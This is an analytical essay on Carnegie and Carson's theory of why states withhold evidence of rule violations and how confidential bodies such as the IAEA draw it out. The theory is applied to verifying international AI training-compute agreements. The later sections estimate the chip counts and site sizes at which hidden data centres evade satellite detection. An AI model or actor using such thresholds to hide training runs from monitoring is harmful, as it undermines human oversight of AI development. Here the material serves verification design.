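# Carnegie and Carson's disclosure dilemmas and the verification of international AI commitments

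## Why states withhold evidence of violations, and how a secretive organisation can help

A disclosure dilemma arises when a government or company holds evidence about whether someone has kept an international rule, and sharing it would bring political benefits but also cause the holder harm, because others would adapt to what they learned. The term comes from the political scientists Allison Carnegie of Columbia University and Austin Carson of the University of Chicago. In *Secrets in Global Governance*, Carnegie and Carson (2020) argue that such dilemmas keep important evidence about war crimes, hidden nuclear plants and unfair trade from the bodies that could use it, and that an international organisation able to keep secrets can get holders to share some of it.

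Their opening case is the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), which the United Nations created in 1993 to try atrocities from the wars there. The United States helped to found and fund the court, but at first American agencies handed over little of their evidence, even though their satellite photographs and intercepted calls were some of the best available. Charles Lane and Thom Shanker, writing in The New York Review of Books in May 1996, described satellite photographs of a 1992 massacre at Brčko. US officials let a UN commission look at them in 1993 but not copy, keep or publish them. By October 1995 the tribunal's chief prosecutor, Richard Goldstone, was complaining to the US embassy that most of what he received came from open sources.

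Officials feared that the perpetrators would adapt to disclosures. Carnegie and Carson report that when Germany released drone photographs of mass graves, Serbian leaders were alerted and went back to scatter the remains. The Christian Science Monitor's *What the US Knows and Won't Reveal* (1995) reports that US officials gave a similar reason for not publishing their own pictures of graves near Srebrenica, although intelligence officials said that the Bosnian Serbs were already digging up one of the sites.

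A change of procedure eased the deadlock. In 1996 the prosecutor's office and the director of the CIA negotiated the terms of the tribunal's non-disclosure rule, Rule 70(B) (Ripley, 2025, *Standards of Admissibility for U.S. Intelligence as Evidence in International Criminal Proceedings*). The ICTY judges in *The Prosecutor v. Slobodan Milosevic* (2002) described Rule 70 as protecting those who give the prosecutor confidential information or leads, with further protection if the prosecutor uses the material in court. American intelligence later helped the prosecutor indict top leaders, including Slobodan Milošević.

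Fear of adaptation was only one reason to withhold the photographs. Lane and Shanker also found that the Pentagon disliked anything that might increase public pressure for military intervention, and this reluctance would have kept the photographs secret even if nobody had worried about spy satellites.

An agreement on artificial intelligence could meet the same difficulty, though this is an inference from the book's theory, as the book does not discuss AI. Governments might agree to cap training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model and a common proposed basis for limits. They might also ban some kinds of training, require tests before release, or oblige developers to guard their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. Any such agreement needs verification, which means the parties check that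 the others are complying. A party that cheated could gain a military or commercial lead, and a forbidden training run may look much like permitted work from outside the building. A party that cannot check has reason to suspect the others, and then reason to cheat first. The evidence needed to settle the matter may be held by someone reluctant to share it, such as an intelligence service that has found a hidden data centre, or a company whose records would prove its compliance but also reveal to competitors how it trains its models. Writing about arms control in general, Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, judged that sharing intelligence creates risks for both the national agencies and the verifying organisation, but that effective verification depends on it.

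### From conveyor belt to vault

Since the work of the political scientist Robert Keohane in the 1980s, most scholars have held that international organisations help states cooperate by spreading information. An organisation collects reports on which states are keeping the rules and passes them on, in Keohane's words, "more or less equally to all members". The members then know who has cheated and can punish the cheat or at least trust it less. Political opinion also favoured openness, from Woodrow Wilson's call for "open covenants" in 1918 to the opening of archives and deliberations after the Cold War.

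By Carnegie and Carson's count, almost half of international organisations have some process for keeping submissions confidential, and several have strengthened it while becoming more open in other respects, which fits this picture badly. They explain that spreading information works well when nobody objects to it. When the information is sensitive, each new recipient can adapt to it, and a holder who expects the organisation to pass everything on will not submit anything. For such material, the organisation should be more like a bank vault than a conveyor belt, two images from a 2018 draft of their theory chapter. The older view is still partly right, because the organisation still publishes its conclusions.

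The theory covers violations that one or a few states can see but most cannot. It excludes violations nobody has noticed, since there is nothing to disclose, and violations everyone can see, since no secret evidence is needed.

### Benefits and costs of disclosure

Carnegie and Carson define sensitive information as private information whose wide release would let others change their behaviour in ways that harm the discloser. Germany could publish a Chinese firm's profits with little harm to itself, so those figures are not sensitive for Germany, even if the firm would object to their release.

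The informed state is the one that holds the evidence, whether about a rival's conduct or its own. Its incrimination benefit is the political gain from disclosing evidence that incriminates a rival or clears itself or its friends. Its adaptation cost is the harm it suffers when others adjust to what the disclosure taught them.

A state that discloses national intelligence usually benefits by exposing someone else. Proof of a secret weapons plant can persuade other governments to support sanctions, and it can deter future violators. The drawback is the loss of sources and methods, meaning the people and techniques that produced the evidence. Officials who read their own calls in a published transcript will change their phones. A government that sees a photograph of its plant may move the work underground, and an informant may go to prison or die. The United States gained a great deal of support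 by publishing photographs of Soviet missiles during the Cuban Missile Crisis. But a CIA memorandum of March 1963 warned that, as a result, the Soviets "will know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future".

Firm-specific data includes formulas, production costs, customer lists and a bank's loan book. Disclosing it may help a state prove that a foreign subsidy cost a company sales, or that its own government paid no such subsidy. But disclosure can also harm the firm. Competitors can copy its product or undercut its price, and investors who misread a complicated loan book may pull their money out of a sound bank. In a trade dispute with the European Union over shipbuilding, South Korea refused to hand over details of input costs, saying that this would put its firms at a disadvantage. The EU could not tell whether that was true or whether the figures would have proved its case.

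A dilemma exists only where the benefit and the cost are both present:

| | No adaptation cost | Adaptation cost |
|---|---|---|
| No incrimination benefit | No dilemma: no reason to share, no harm in sharing | No dilemma: the holder stays silent |
| Incrimination benefit | No dilemma: the holder publishes | Disclosure dilemma |

The adaptation cost can be absent. The target may lack the money to move its plant, or may already know about the satellite. Commercial data goes out of date. But the holder decides based on its estimate of the cost, which may well be too high. Ripley reports that international judges and prosecutors find that agencies often think their information is more secret than it is. The Reagan administration released intercepted Libyan messages in 1986 to justify an air strike, and Lane and Shanker saw no lasting damage to American intelligence from it. The theory applies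 whether the fear is exaggerated or accurate, since either will keep a state quiet. The difference matters more to someone designing an agreement, because persuasion might reduce an exaggerated fear without any new institution.

### Why partial disclosure falls short

A state could try to publish its conclusion without revealing how it knows, which intelligence officers call scrubbing. But the omitted details are often the useful ones. A prosecutor cannot build an indictment on a summary, and a trade dispute may depend on one firm's balance sheet or its contracts with suppliers. Peacekeepers who learn only that somebody broke a ceasefire do not know where to look. In September 1994 the CIA gave the Yugoslavia tribunal a thousand pages of refugee testimony. According to Lane and Shanker, declassification had diluted it so much that it was almost useless to the prosecution.

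Scrubbing details from evidence also damages the state's credibility. A government that accuses a rival or declares itself innocent has an obvious stake in the outcome. Without details that would let them judge the claim despite that stake, other governments may reasonably suspect manipulation.

A state that tells only trusted allies can share the full details, but it leaves too many other governments unpersuaded. Carnegie and Carson give the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites and whose Board of Governors represents a range of member states. The United States might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence about a suspected weapons programme but still need the votes of Ghana and Estonia. The allies are also likely to have needed the least persuading.

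The organisation mostly has to get such evidence from states, on terms they accept. To gather it itself, it would need governments to give it the power to spy or to force companies to open their books, and it could later use that power against them. Governments would also have to pay for the work.

### The confidential organisation as a third option

The remaining option is to tell an international organisation that will keep the details secret. Such an organisation needs what Carnegie and Carson call a confidentiality system, meaning the rules, staff vetting and secure storage that limit access to sensitive submissions. Sharing evidence this way takes three steps.

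The organisation first receives the material and protects it. Intelligence officers may brief a handful of senior officials in person and leave a file to be kept in a safe, while a trade dispute may need an encrypted system for sending large volumes of company data to lawyers and panelists. Either way, the organisation has to grade documents by sensitivity, decide which staff may see them, and punish leaks.

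The organisation's experts then vet the claim by comparing the submission with other states' reports and whatever else they know. If the organisation has inspectors, it can also send them to investigate. Vetting means that someone without a stake in the outcome has examined the details, which isn't possible when a state makes an accusation scrubbed of sensitive details.

Finally, the organisation publishes its findings but withholds the details. It may write a full report for a few authorised staff and a redacted one for everyone else. If inspectors following a tip find their own evidence, the organisation can publish that and leave out the tip.

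This arrangement depends on secure handling of evidence and a reputation for neutral expertise. The reputation matters more than it would in an open organisation, because member states must accept findings without seeing the evidence behind them. Organisations build it by relying on technical specialists, paying attention to the nationalities of their staff, and rejecting bad evidence. Neutrality in judging evidence does not guarantee a balanced supply of it. An organisation that hears mostly from one side could assess every item fairly and still spend its time investigating that side's enemies.

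Secrecy need not be perfect, because a state will submit evidence once the benefit exceeds the remaining risk of harm. One official told Carnegie and Carson that members of his organisation expect a few states known for cyber espionage to get into some of its systems. The members still found the system useful because it kept out nearly everyone else. Such protection is reassuring when the danger comes from many states, but it reduces the risk much less when the one government that must not learn the secret is also one of the few that can break in. *Briefly Noted* (2021), a notice of the book in the journal *Ethics & International Affairs*, asks for more detail on what confidentiality systems cost and which designs suit which organisations.

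### The decision in numbers

Carnegie and Carson present the informed state's choice as a decision tree. The state stays silent if disclosure would bring it no incrimination benefit. If there is a benefit and wide release would not harm its interests, it publishes the evidence. If wide release would harm its interests, it looks for an organisation that can both assess the evidence credibly and protect it. It submits the evidence if it finds one, and otherwise usually withholds it.

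This example uses invented numbers that are not from the book. Suppose full publication has an incrimination benefit of 10 and an adaptation cost of 15, and silence is worth zero. Publication yields 10 − 15 = −5, so the state stays silent. Now suppose the state can submit the evidence to a confidential body instead. It keeps 80% of the benefit, because the body's finding persuades most of the governments that the raw evidence would have persuaded, and bears 20% of the cost, because the body sometimes leaks. Submission yields 8 − 3 = 5, so the state submits the evidence.

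With these figures, the body could leak much more and still be worth using. Submission is better than silence as long as the remaining cost is below 8, so the body may leave up to about 53% of the original cost in place. But if the percentages and B stay fixed while C grows, silence is better again once C passes 40, so states would still withhold the most dangerous secrets. A state with C between 2.5 and 10 would have published its evidence if there were no confidential body, but now does better by submitting it privately. The body therefore keeps some evidence from the public, as well as bringing out evidence that nobody would have seen.

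If the evidence shows that the state itself broke the rule, B is negative. If B is −10, submission yields −8 − 3 = −11. Perfect secrecy would improve that only to −8, because the published finding would still harm the state. This comparison assumes that silence has a value of zero. If an agreement obliges parties to produce their records, or if others treat a refusal as a sign of guilt, silence is worth less than zero, which could change the state's choice even though secrecy alone cannot.

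### What the theory predicts

Carnegie and Carson expect states that are guaranteed discretion to share evidence of rivals' violations, and evidence that clears themselves or their friends, but not to admit their own violations. A state with proof against itself or an ally faces no disclosure dilemma and simply keeps the proof, usually without outsiders learning that it exists. If the same holds for AI, an organisation that relied on voluntary submissions would learn about hidden projects mainly from the rivals of whoever was running them.

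Two hypotheses follow, both for cases in which others would adapt to the evidence in ways that hurt the state holding it. The first is that informed states will share more sensitive information with an organisation that protects it better, especially information about their rivals. The second is that better protection will make the organisation more successful at promoting cooperation and make that cooperation deeper, especially where a rival's conduct threatens the informed state. The reasoning is that potential violators will see a greater risk of detection, so other states will have less to fear from keeping their own promises.

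The hypothesis about cooperation depends on more than a rise in submissions. The extra evidence must also be accurate, the organisation must act on it, and potential violators must notice. To test both hypotheses, Carnegie and Carson compare what states disclosed, and how well they cooperated, before and after organisations changed their confidentiality systems. Most of the changes they study strengthened secrecy, but in the arbitration of foreign investment disputes, leaks and a crisis of legitimacy weakened it.

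## What the record of nuclear, trade, war crimes and investment bodies shows

Carnegie and Carson made their before-and-after comparisons in four fields. The measures below come from the 2018 draft of Carnegie and Carson's theory chapter.

| Field and organisation | Change in protection | Measure of disclosure | Measure of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Stronger | Intelligence submitted | Facility closures |
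| Trade: World Trade Organization (WTO) | Stronger | Redactions | Trade |
| War crimes: tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda | Stronger | Intelligence submitted | Indictments and arrests |
| Foreign investment: International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID) | Weaker | Redactions | Foreign direct investment |

Carnegie and Carson report results in the direction they expected. However, the theory chapter and the abstract of the nuclear study give no effect sizes, so these summaries support the claim that secrecy helps but don't show how much.

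Carnegie and Carson's finding that almost half of international organisations have some confidentiality process comes from a separate survey, which according to *Briefly Noted* covered 106 organisations. The processes vary a great deal. Carnegie and Carson mention a three-tier classification system for banking documents at the International Monetary Fund, and a clause in the chemical weapons treaty requiring its organisation to take "every precaution" with confidential information. The prevalence of such processes is some evidence that governments find them useful, but it cannot show that they work.

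### Nuclear intelligence

Until 1991 the IAEA inspected only the sites that governments chose to declare, and it had never carried out a special inspection of a suspect site. Mohamed ElBaradei, who later ran the agency, described it in that period as "a beat cop with a blindfold". Carnegie and Carson quote him in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), an article about when governments publicise violations.

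After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors learned that Iraq had hidden a very large weapons programme from them. The International Atomic Energy Agency then began to accept intelligence from member states about other members. Mark Hibbs, a nuclear specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, writes in *Intel Inside* (2012) that the agency built a system to process, evaluate and protect outside information, hired experts in satellite and aerial images, and shifted effort from routine checks of declared activities to finding hidden ones. According to *Briefly Noted*, the new approach let the agency act on American intelligence and insist on visiting additional sites in Iran.

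In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) used new data on intelligence disclosures to the IAEA and analysed every case of nuclear proliferation. They found that stronger protection led to more intelligence sharing and fewer suspected nuclear facilities. The book's chapter *Nuclear Proliferation* (2020) reports the same two findings.

Counting secret disclosures is difficult, since a successful one may leave no public trace. Carnegie and Carson's replication data include files from the CIA's public reading room, the IAEA, the US National Archives and two research archives in Washington. American disclosures are probably easier to find there than French or Russian ones. The data could also understate or overstate the increase in sharing after the reforms. Recent files are more often still classified, which would hide some of the sharing. But an agency that openly relies on intelligence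 also mentions it more, which would make the increase look larger than it was. Acton, writing separately, also thought that sharing had become more common, particularly during the IAEA's investigation of Iran. That one long and unusually prominent case may account for much of the trend.

The fall in suspected facilities is harder to interpret. A facility becomes suspected only when somebody notices signs of it, so the number could fall because governments gave up illicit plants or because they hid them better. But extra intelligence should give inspectors more sites to suspect, at least at first, so a fall despite that would be impressive. Iran's enrichment plant at Fordo suggests some caution about deterrence. American intelligence exposed it in 2009, well after the reforms, so the prospect of detection had not stopped Iran from building it.

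A simple comparison of the years before and after 1991 also cannot separate the effect of protecting intelligence from the effects of other changes in the same period. Carnegie and Carson argue that reform usually needs a political shock, and that the end of the Cold War made room for the changes at the IAEA. That shock could have reduced proliferation without any help from confidentiality. As they note in their 2018 article, large coalitions against a violator became much easier to assemble after the Cold War. The agency's inspection powers also grew during the 1990s, culminating in a 1997 agreement called the Additional Protocol.

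The Carnegie and Carson book considers the Cold War as an alternative explanation in its nuclear chapter, and in the draft they say they control for many other influences on disclosure. Their theory also predicts that better protection of intelligence should increase disclosures about rivals more than about friends, a difference that would not be expected from a general thaw. *Briefly Noted* describes such a pattern, in which American submissions drew more scrutiny to Iran than to Pakistan. This supports the theory, but the United States might have pursued Iran harder once it was no longer occupied with the Soviet Union, however the agency handled its files.

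### Trade, war crimes and investment

In trade disputes, the sensitive information is business secrets. In 1998 Brazil accused Canada of unfairly subsidising its aircraft industry. Canada had a lot of information that could have helped clear it but withheld much of it, which made it look more like a violator. The WTO introduced reforms to protect firms' secrets better and brought in experts in economics and firm behaviour to assess them. Carnegie and Carson report that sensitive disclosures became more common and that trade grew in sectors where sensitive information is especially common. Looking at particular sectors is a better test than comparing total trade, because a worldwide boom should have raised trade in the other sectors too.

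The measure of disclosure is weaker. Counting redactions is sensible because only submitted details can be redacted. But a new confidentiality rule could encourage lawyers to mark as secret figures they would previously have submitted openly, which would increase redactions even if the panel received no more evidence than before.

Carnegie and Carson argue that a war crimes tribunal with access to intelligence is more successful at securing indictments and arrests. The Yugoslavia tribunal seems to fit well, since American intelligence helped to indict Slobodan Milošević after the tribunal had agreed to protect what it received. The tribunal had adopted its rule protecting confidential evidence by the mid-1990s, but the newspaper reports that Carnegie and Carson cite date the American and British promise of evidence about top Yugoslav leaders to April 1999. The reports describe US evidence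 strengthening the case against Milošević that May. By then NATO was bombing Yugoslavia over Kosovo, and its members had a much stronger motive to see him charged. The theory requires both a motive and protection, so the episode is consistent with it, but it doesn't show how much of the evidence would have arrived without the rule.

ICSID, which arbitrates claims by foreign investors against governments, is useful to the argument because its protection of secrets weakened. Leaks and a crisis of legitimacy pushed it towards openness. *Briefly Noted* concludes that more transparency about how disputes reach an organisation can harm its ability to uphold its rules. If cooperation improved where secrecy increased and suffered where secrecy declined, a single worldwide trend is a less plausible explanation for all the cases, which helps answer the Cold War objection. However, the crisis of legitimacy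 is a confounding event, since it could discourage investors and governments from relying on ICSID even if all their secrets stayed safe.

Carnegie and Carson found that leaks of secret information were rare in the organisations they studied, and that practitioners thought the protections broadly reliable. Interviewees attributed this to staff cultures that reward discretion and to the practice of limiting access to a short list of vetted people. Small organisations with narrow jobs kept secrets better. For example, a state takes much less risk in giving a file to the WTO's dispute staff than in giving it to the United Nations bureaucracy.

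### Selective disclosure and the dispute over the IAEA

Carnegie and Carson predict that states will report on rivals but not on themselves or their allies, a pattern they call selective disclosure. They accept that this is a form of power, and liken it to the "second face of power", political scientists' term for influence over which questions come up for decision. A government can direct an organisation's attention without bribes or threats by supplying a lot of information on one country and none on another. Powerful states hold most of the world's intelligence, and Carnegie and Carson do not claim that everyone gains equally. According to *Briefly Noted*, the United States gives the IAEA more intelligence than any other country does.

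Carnegie and Carson also concede a loss of accountability. Members must accept conclusions without seeing all the evidence, which increases the risk of corruption and of judgments that nobody can check. They reply that an organisation can still fairly assess whatever it receives, and that its reputation may survive lopsided submissions because outsiders rarely know who submitted what. That is not very reassuring, since outsiders' ignorance could also protect the reputation of an organisation that was biased. Their book won a prize from a section of the American Political Science Association in 2021, and Claudia Hillebrand of Cardiff University, reviewing it in *Perspectives on Politics*, called it "a fine contribution". She also thought it offered plenty of material for "further normative analysis", and accountability is an obvious subject for that.

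IAEA member states have fought over the agency's use of intelligence. In 2011 its director general, Yukiya Amano, suggested that Iran had done nuclear weapons work, relying partly on intelligence from member states. Russia objected, and its diplomats began calling the agency's approach "intelligence-driven" instead of "information-driven", the agency's own term. Hibbs says they worried that bad information might give the United States a pretext to interfere in countries where Russia had allies and interests. Iran's ambassador accused Western countries of using the case to intrude on the national security affairs of developing states. In September 2012 member states asked Amano to explain the agency's plans to its board. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) estimated that perhaps a dozen states, led by Russia, were unwilling to endorse them. Amano said the changes had "basic support" but acknowledged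 questions about how far they should go.

Hibbs's account complicates the idea that states can share intelligence fully with an international organisation because it will keep their secrets. He writes that when a country gives the IAEA photographs of suspicious activity elsewhere, it degrades them first, which makes them harder to authenticate. If states blur the evidence even for the agency's own experts, confidential sharing still has some of the credibility problem that affects public accusations.

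The other detail is that in late 2012 the Associated Press published an Iranian document with calculations of nuclear weapon yields. Officials of a country critical of Iran's programme had given it the document. Hibbs concluded from his conversations that the IAEA had probably already seen and evaluated it. Some in Vienna speculated that disgruntled Israeli or Western officials had leaked it to obstruct a negotiated settlement. Rules binding the agency's own staff could not have prevented a leak by a government.

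The agency has both accepted and rejected intelligence. In 2003 ElBaradei concluded that claims of renewed nuclear work in Iraq were not genuine. Carnegie and Carson think this sort of independence builds trust. But Hibbs observes that in critical cases the agency's credibility depends on the director general's judgment, which members have limited means to check. Jenkins reports in *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices* that Tariq Rauf and Robert Kelley, who both worked at the IAEA during the investigation of Iran, called the lack of a transparent process a structural weakness.

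### When exposing a violation weakens the rule

The book treats fear of exposing sources and trade secrets as the main obstacle to disclosure. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* examines a different reason for silence. A government that supports a rule may hide someone else's violation to protect the rule.

Carnegie and Carson describe two ways that exposing violations can do damage. Under the pessimism mechanism, states learn that cheating is more common than they thought and conclude that their own reputations would suffer less if they cheated. This can happen even when the violator is far away. Under the threat mechanism, a state learns that a neighbour or enemy has gained a dangerous advantage and breaks the rule to defend itself. This requires a violation that endangers somebody, such as a secret weapons programme.

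Carnegie and Carson build a game with an enforcer, a possible violator and a neighbour. The enforcer, unlike the neighbour, sees whether the violator has built a bomb. The enforcer can publish the evidence or conceal it. If it publishes, the violator may back down or accept punishment, and the neighbour then decides whether to build a bomb too.

An example with invented values shows why an enforcer might conceal a violation. Suppose that compliance is worth 5 to the violator's neighbour, and that a bomb of its own is worth 3, plus a further 6 if the violator has one, because the neighbour can then defend itself. If the neighbour knows that the violator has no bomb, it complies, because 3 is less than 5. If it knows that the violator has one, it builds, because 9 is greater than 5. If it thinks a hidden bomb exists with probability *r*, it builds when 3 + 6*r* is greater than 5, or when *r*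 is above one third. An enforcer that cannot make the violator disarm can therefore prevent a second bomb by staying silent, provided that the neighbour's estimate of *r* remains below one third.

Carnegie and Carson's mathematical model covers only the threat mechanism. To keep the model simple, they assume that a state gains the same from complying however many others comply, which leaves out the effect of pessimism. They rely on the historical documents and on research in other settings, such as tax compliance, to support that effect.

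In Carnegie and Carson's model, the enforcer conceals a violation only when exposing it would not reverse it and would probably lead others to commit violations too. They checked this prediction against 13 nuclear programmes active after the late 1960s, using declassified records of what American officials believed and did.

| | US expected the violator to back down | US did not expect it to back down |
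|---|---|---|
| Low risk of others following | Publicised: Algeria, Libya | Publicised: Brazil, Argentina |
| High risk of others following | Publicised: North Korea, Iraq after 1990, Taiwan, South Korea | Concealed: Israel, India, Pakistan, Iraq before 1990, South Africa |

Carnegie and Carson code all 13 cases as fitting their theory, although they say that more than one explanation was sufficient for Pakistan. Israel is the best documented of their five concealed cases. By 1969 the United States had determined that Israel had a weapon, and American officials saw no way to make it disarm. They feared that Arab states would seek Soviet protection or their own bombs, and that other countries would refuse to sign the new Non-Proliferation Treaty. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". Nixon and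 Prime Minister Golda Meir then agreed in 1969 to keep the programme secret.

South Korea turned out differently because Washington had leverage as its supplier of military protection, aid and loans, and expected pressure to succeed. US officials quietly consulted potential nuclear suppliers and authorised leaks to newspapers, and South Korea suspended its formal weapons programme in December 1976. The United States did not hide Brazil's programme. It doubted that pressure would work but saw little danger that other countries would seek weapons in response, since Brazil and Argentina were talking to each other and neither expected the other to build a bomb.

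Carnegie and Carson argue that the United States was not just shielding its friends, because it also concealed the programmes of India and Iraq, which were not allies. The exposure of South Korea, which was an ally, qualifies the book's assumption that states protect their allies from incriminating evidence. States may expose an ally when they expect exposure to stop its programme. Still, the test is modest, because it covers only 13 cases and Carnegie and Carson coded them themselves. They also define publicity broadly enough to include private sharing with other governments and international organisations. A confidential submission to the IAEA would therefore count as publicity here, whereas the book treats it as an alternative to publicity.

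A confidentiality system can protect a state's sources, but the organisation still publishes its finding, so a state that fears the reaction to the finding will not submit evidence merely because its sources are safe. The draft of the book gives Pakistan in 1978 as an example of a disclosure dilemma. American officials knew that Pakistan had misled them about its weapons programme, and withheld the information even though publishing it would have helped to organise a response. The 2018 article includes Pakistan's programme among those that the United States hid to avoid encouraging others. Better protection at the IAEA would have removed the risk to sources but not the fear of encouraging others.

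Concealment also does long-term harm. Once states realise that the enforcer hides some violations, they are less reassured by its silence. In the example above, a neighbour that puts the chance of a hidden bomb above one third will build its own even if no hidden bomb exists. The enforcer would like to promise to reveal everything, but the promise is not credible because it will want to break it when it finds a violation it cannot reverse. In the article's online appendix, Carnegie and Carson compare this with a monitor, such as the IAEA, that cannot hide a violation. They suggest that American concealment, including of Iraq's programme in the 1980s, may be part of the reason why governments gave the IAEA more power after 1990. That remedy works best for violations that inspectors can find on their own. Where they depend on national intelligence for the first lead, a member state can still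 keep a violation from them by saying nothing.

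## Reporting a rival's hidden AI project

A government that discovered a rival's secret AI project in late 2026 would have no international inspectorate to report it to. In July, 1,386 employees of AI companies, including the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientist of OpenAI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

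Governments have agreed on much less than a system for reporting a rival's hidden AI project. At a summit in Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for AI incidents. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that neither includes a means of verification or enforcement. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants each government to be able to alert the other quickly when one of its own models causes serious trouble. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by mid-November no public statement had explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

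Before the next round of the dialogue, due in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent announced afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi's call for coordination against AI safety risks but does not mention the incident channel. Neither account describes a way for one country to check the other's work. Trump also told the wider summit that he opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes'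 *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

Even once it is running, the incident channel would be a poor way to report a hidden project. The accused government would be the first to read the tip, and it could deny the claim and start looking for the informant. No neutral body would check the evidence for anyone else.

### What a hidden site could do

Suppose from here on that a group of states, including the United States and China, has agreed to declare every training run above 10²⁶ operations. Each declaration names the data centre, which becomes a declared facility. A party breaks the agreement if it fails to declare such a run.

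A secret data centre with 10,000 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips would take about 289 days to reach a training threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Each chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might use 40% of that capacity, so the data centre would perform 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second. Dividing 10²⁶ by that rate gives 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds. The table repeats the calculation for other sizes and for stricter thresholds.

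| H100-class chips | Time to reach 10²⁶ | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 2.9 days | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 289 days | 29 days | 2.9 days |
| 1,000 | 7.9 years | 289 days | 29 days |

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate which sites outsiders could find. Satellite images usually reveal a site of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draws around 10 megawatts, if the owner doesn't try to hide it. Smaller sites are much harder to distinguish from ordinary buildings. They conclude that nobody can fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. A site in this range could complete an undeclared run of 10²⁶ operations in one to ten months.

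Chip sales give a rough upper limit on how many chips a hidden project could have. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Most of those may be in ordinary commercial use.

The estimate of what satellites can detect comes from a single analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. If they can, they would want to keep that ability secret. An agency that exposed a site of 3,000 chips would show every other government that sites of that size can be detected.

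A hidden site might also do dangerous work without breaking the agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, note that many near-frontier models of 2025 took only slightly more than 10²⁴ operations to train. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ to train DeepSeek-R1, so it would not have had to declare that run under the example agreement. Inspectors could therefore correctly find that a suspected site had never carried out a run of 10²⁶ operations, even though it had produced a model close to the best in the world.

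Lowering the threshold would catch more of these models but would also make the inspectorate's search harder. If the threshold were 10²⁵ operations, 1,000 chips would be enough to exceed it within a year, and a site that size is much smaller than those satellites reliably reveal. Any fixed threshold also becomes less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, if a model takes 289 days to train on 10,000 chips this year, an equally capable model would take about 96 days on the same chips next year.

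### Following one tip

Suppose an engineer tells country A's intelligence service that country B is training a model on 50,000 H100-class chips at an undeclared site. The run will pass 10²⁶ operations after 58 days. Country A can stay silent, publish the information, or share it with a confidential inspectorate, if the agreement has created one.

Staying silent protects the engineer, who can keep reporting, and lets A respond alone, perhaps by speeding up its own research or tightening its export controls. The earlier numerical example gave silence a value of zero, but a government that sees AI as a race may value advance knowledge of a rival's plans highly. An inspectorate would then have to offer A more than a small gain to get the tip.

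The benefit of publishing depends on who believes A. The most useful audience may be the governments that host the chip industry. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, that the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the lithography machines needed to produce them, and that three firms, two of them South Korean, make the specialised memory. Those governments could do a lot to slow B's project if A convinced them. But the details that would convince them would also help B identify the engineer. If A publishes only a location, B can reply that the building is a commercial data centre, and a satellite photograph won't settle whether that is true.

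In a confidential submission, A gives the engineer's account to a few of the inspectorate's staff. They compare it with satellite images, electricity records and chip sales, then ask B for access to the site. If inspectors there find records of an undeclared run, the inspectorate can publish the finding without mentioning the engineer. The Taiwanese, Dutch and South Korean governments then have a finding from someone other than B's rival.

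This is the theory's remedy working as intended, but the inspection itself can point to the source. If the site is visible from orbit, B cannot tell whether the inspectors came because of a photograph or because somebody talked. If only insiders knew about the site, the inspectors' arrival shows B that one of them probably talked. The inspectorate therefore gives human sources the least protection at the best-hidden sites, where their information is most needed. Inspecting several other buildings at the same time would provide some cover, but less if nobody would otherwise think of visiting the hidden site.

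In the earlier example, submission gave A a net gain of 8 − 3 = 5, because only 20% of the original loss of 15 remained. If the inspectors' arrival exposes the engineer so often that 60% remains, the net gain falls to 8 − 9 = −1, and A stays silent even though nobody at the inspectorate has leaked anything.

Inspectors would also have to act quickly. The violation takes 58 days, so if they spent two months vetting the tip, they would arrive after the run had passed the threshold. By then B could have copied the model weights elsewhere and put the chips to permitted work. A search might still succeed, since researchers usually keep records of their experiments. But a deliberative body whose board meets a few times a year would be badly suited to handling such a short violation.

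The inspectors' task also depends on how the agreement defines a violation. Under the example agreement, a building full of undeclared chips is only suspicious, and inspectors must find out what the chips have been computing. Scher and colleagues drafted a different agreement for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley research group that wants a long halt to work on superintelligence. Their draft would prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility, so inspectors could confirm the engineer's tip by counting chips. However, this rule would cover many more owners, since 16 H100s cost only about $500,000 in 2025.

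### What the proposed inspectorates would do with intelligence

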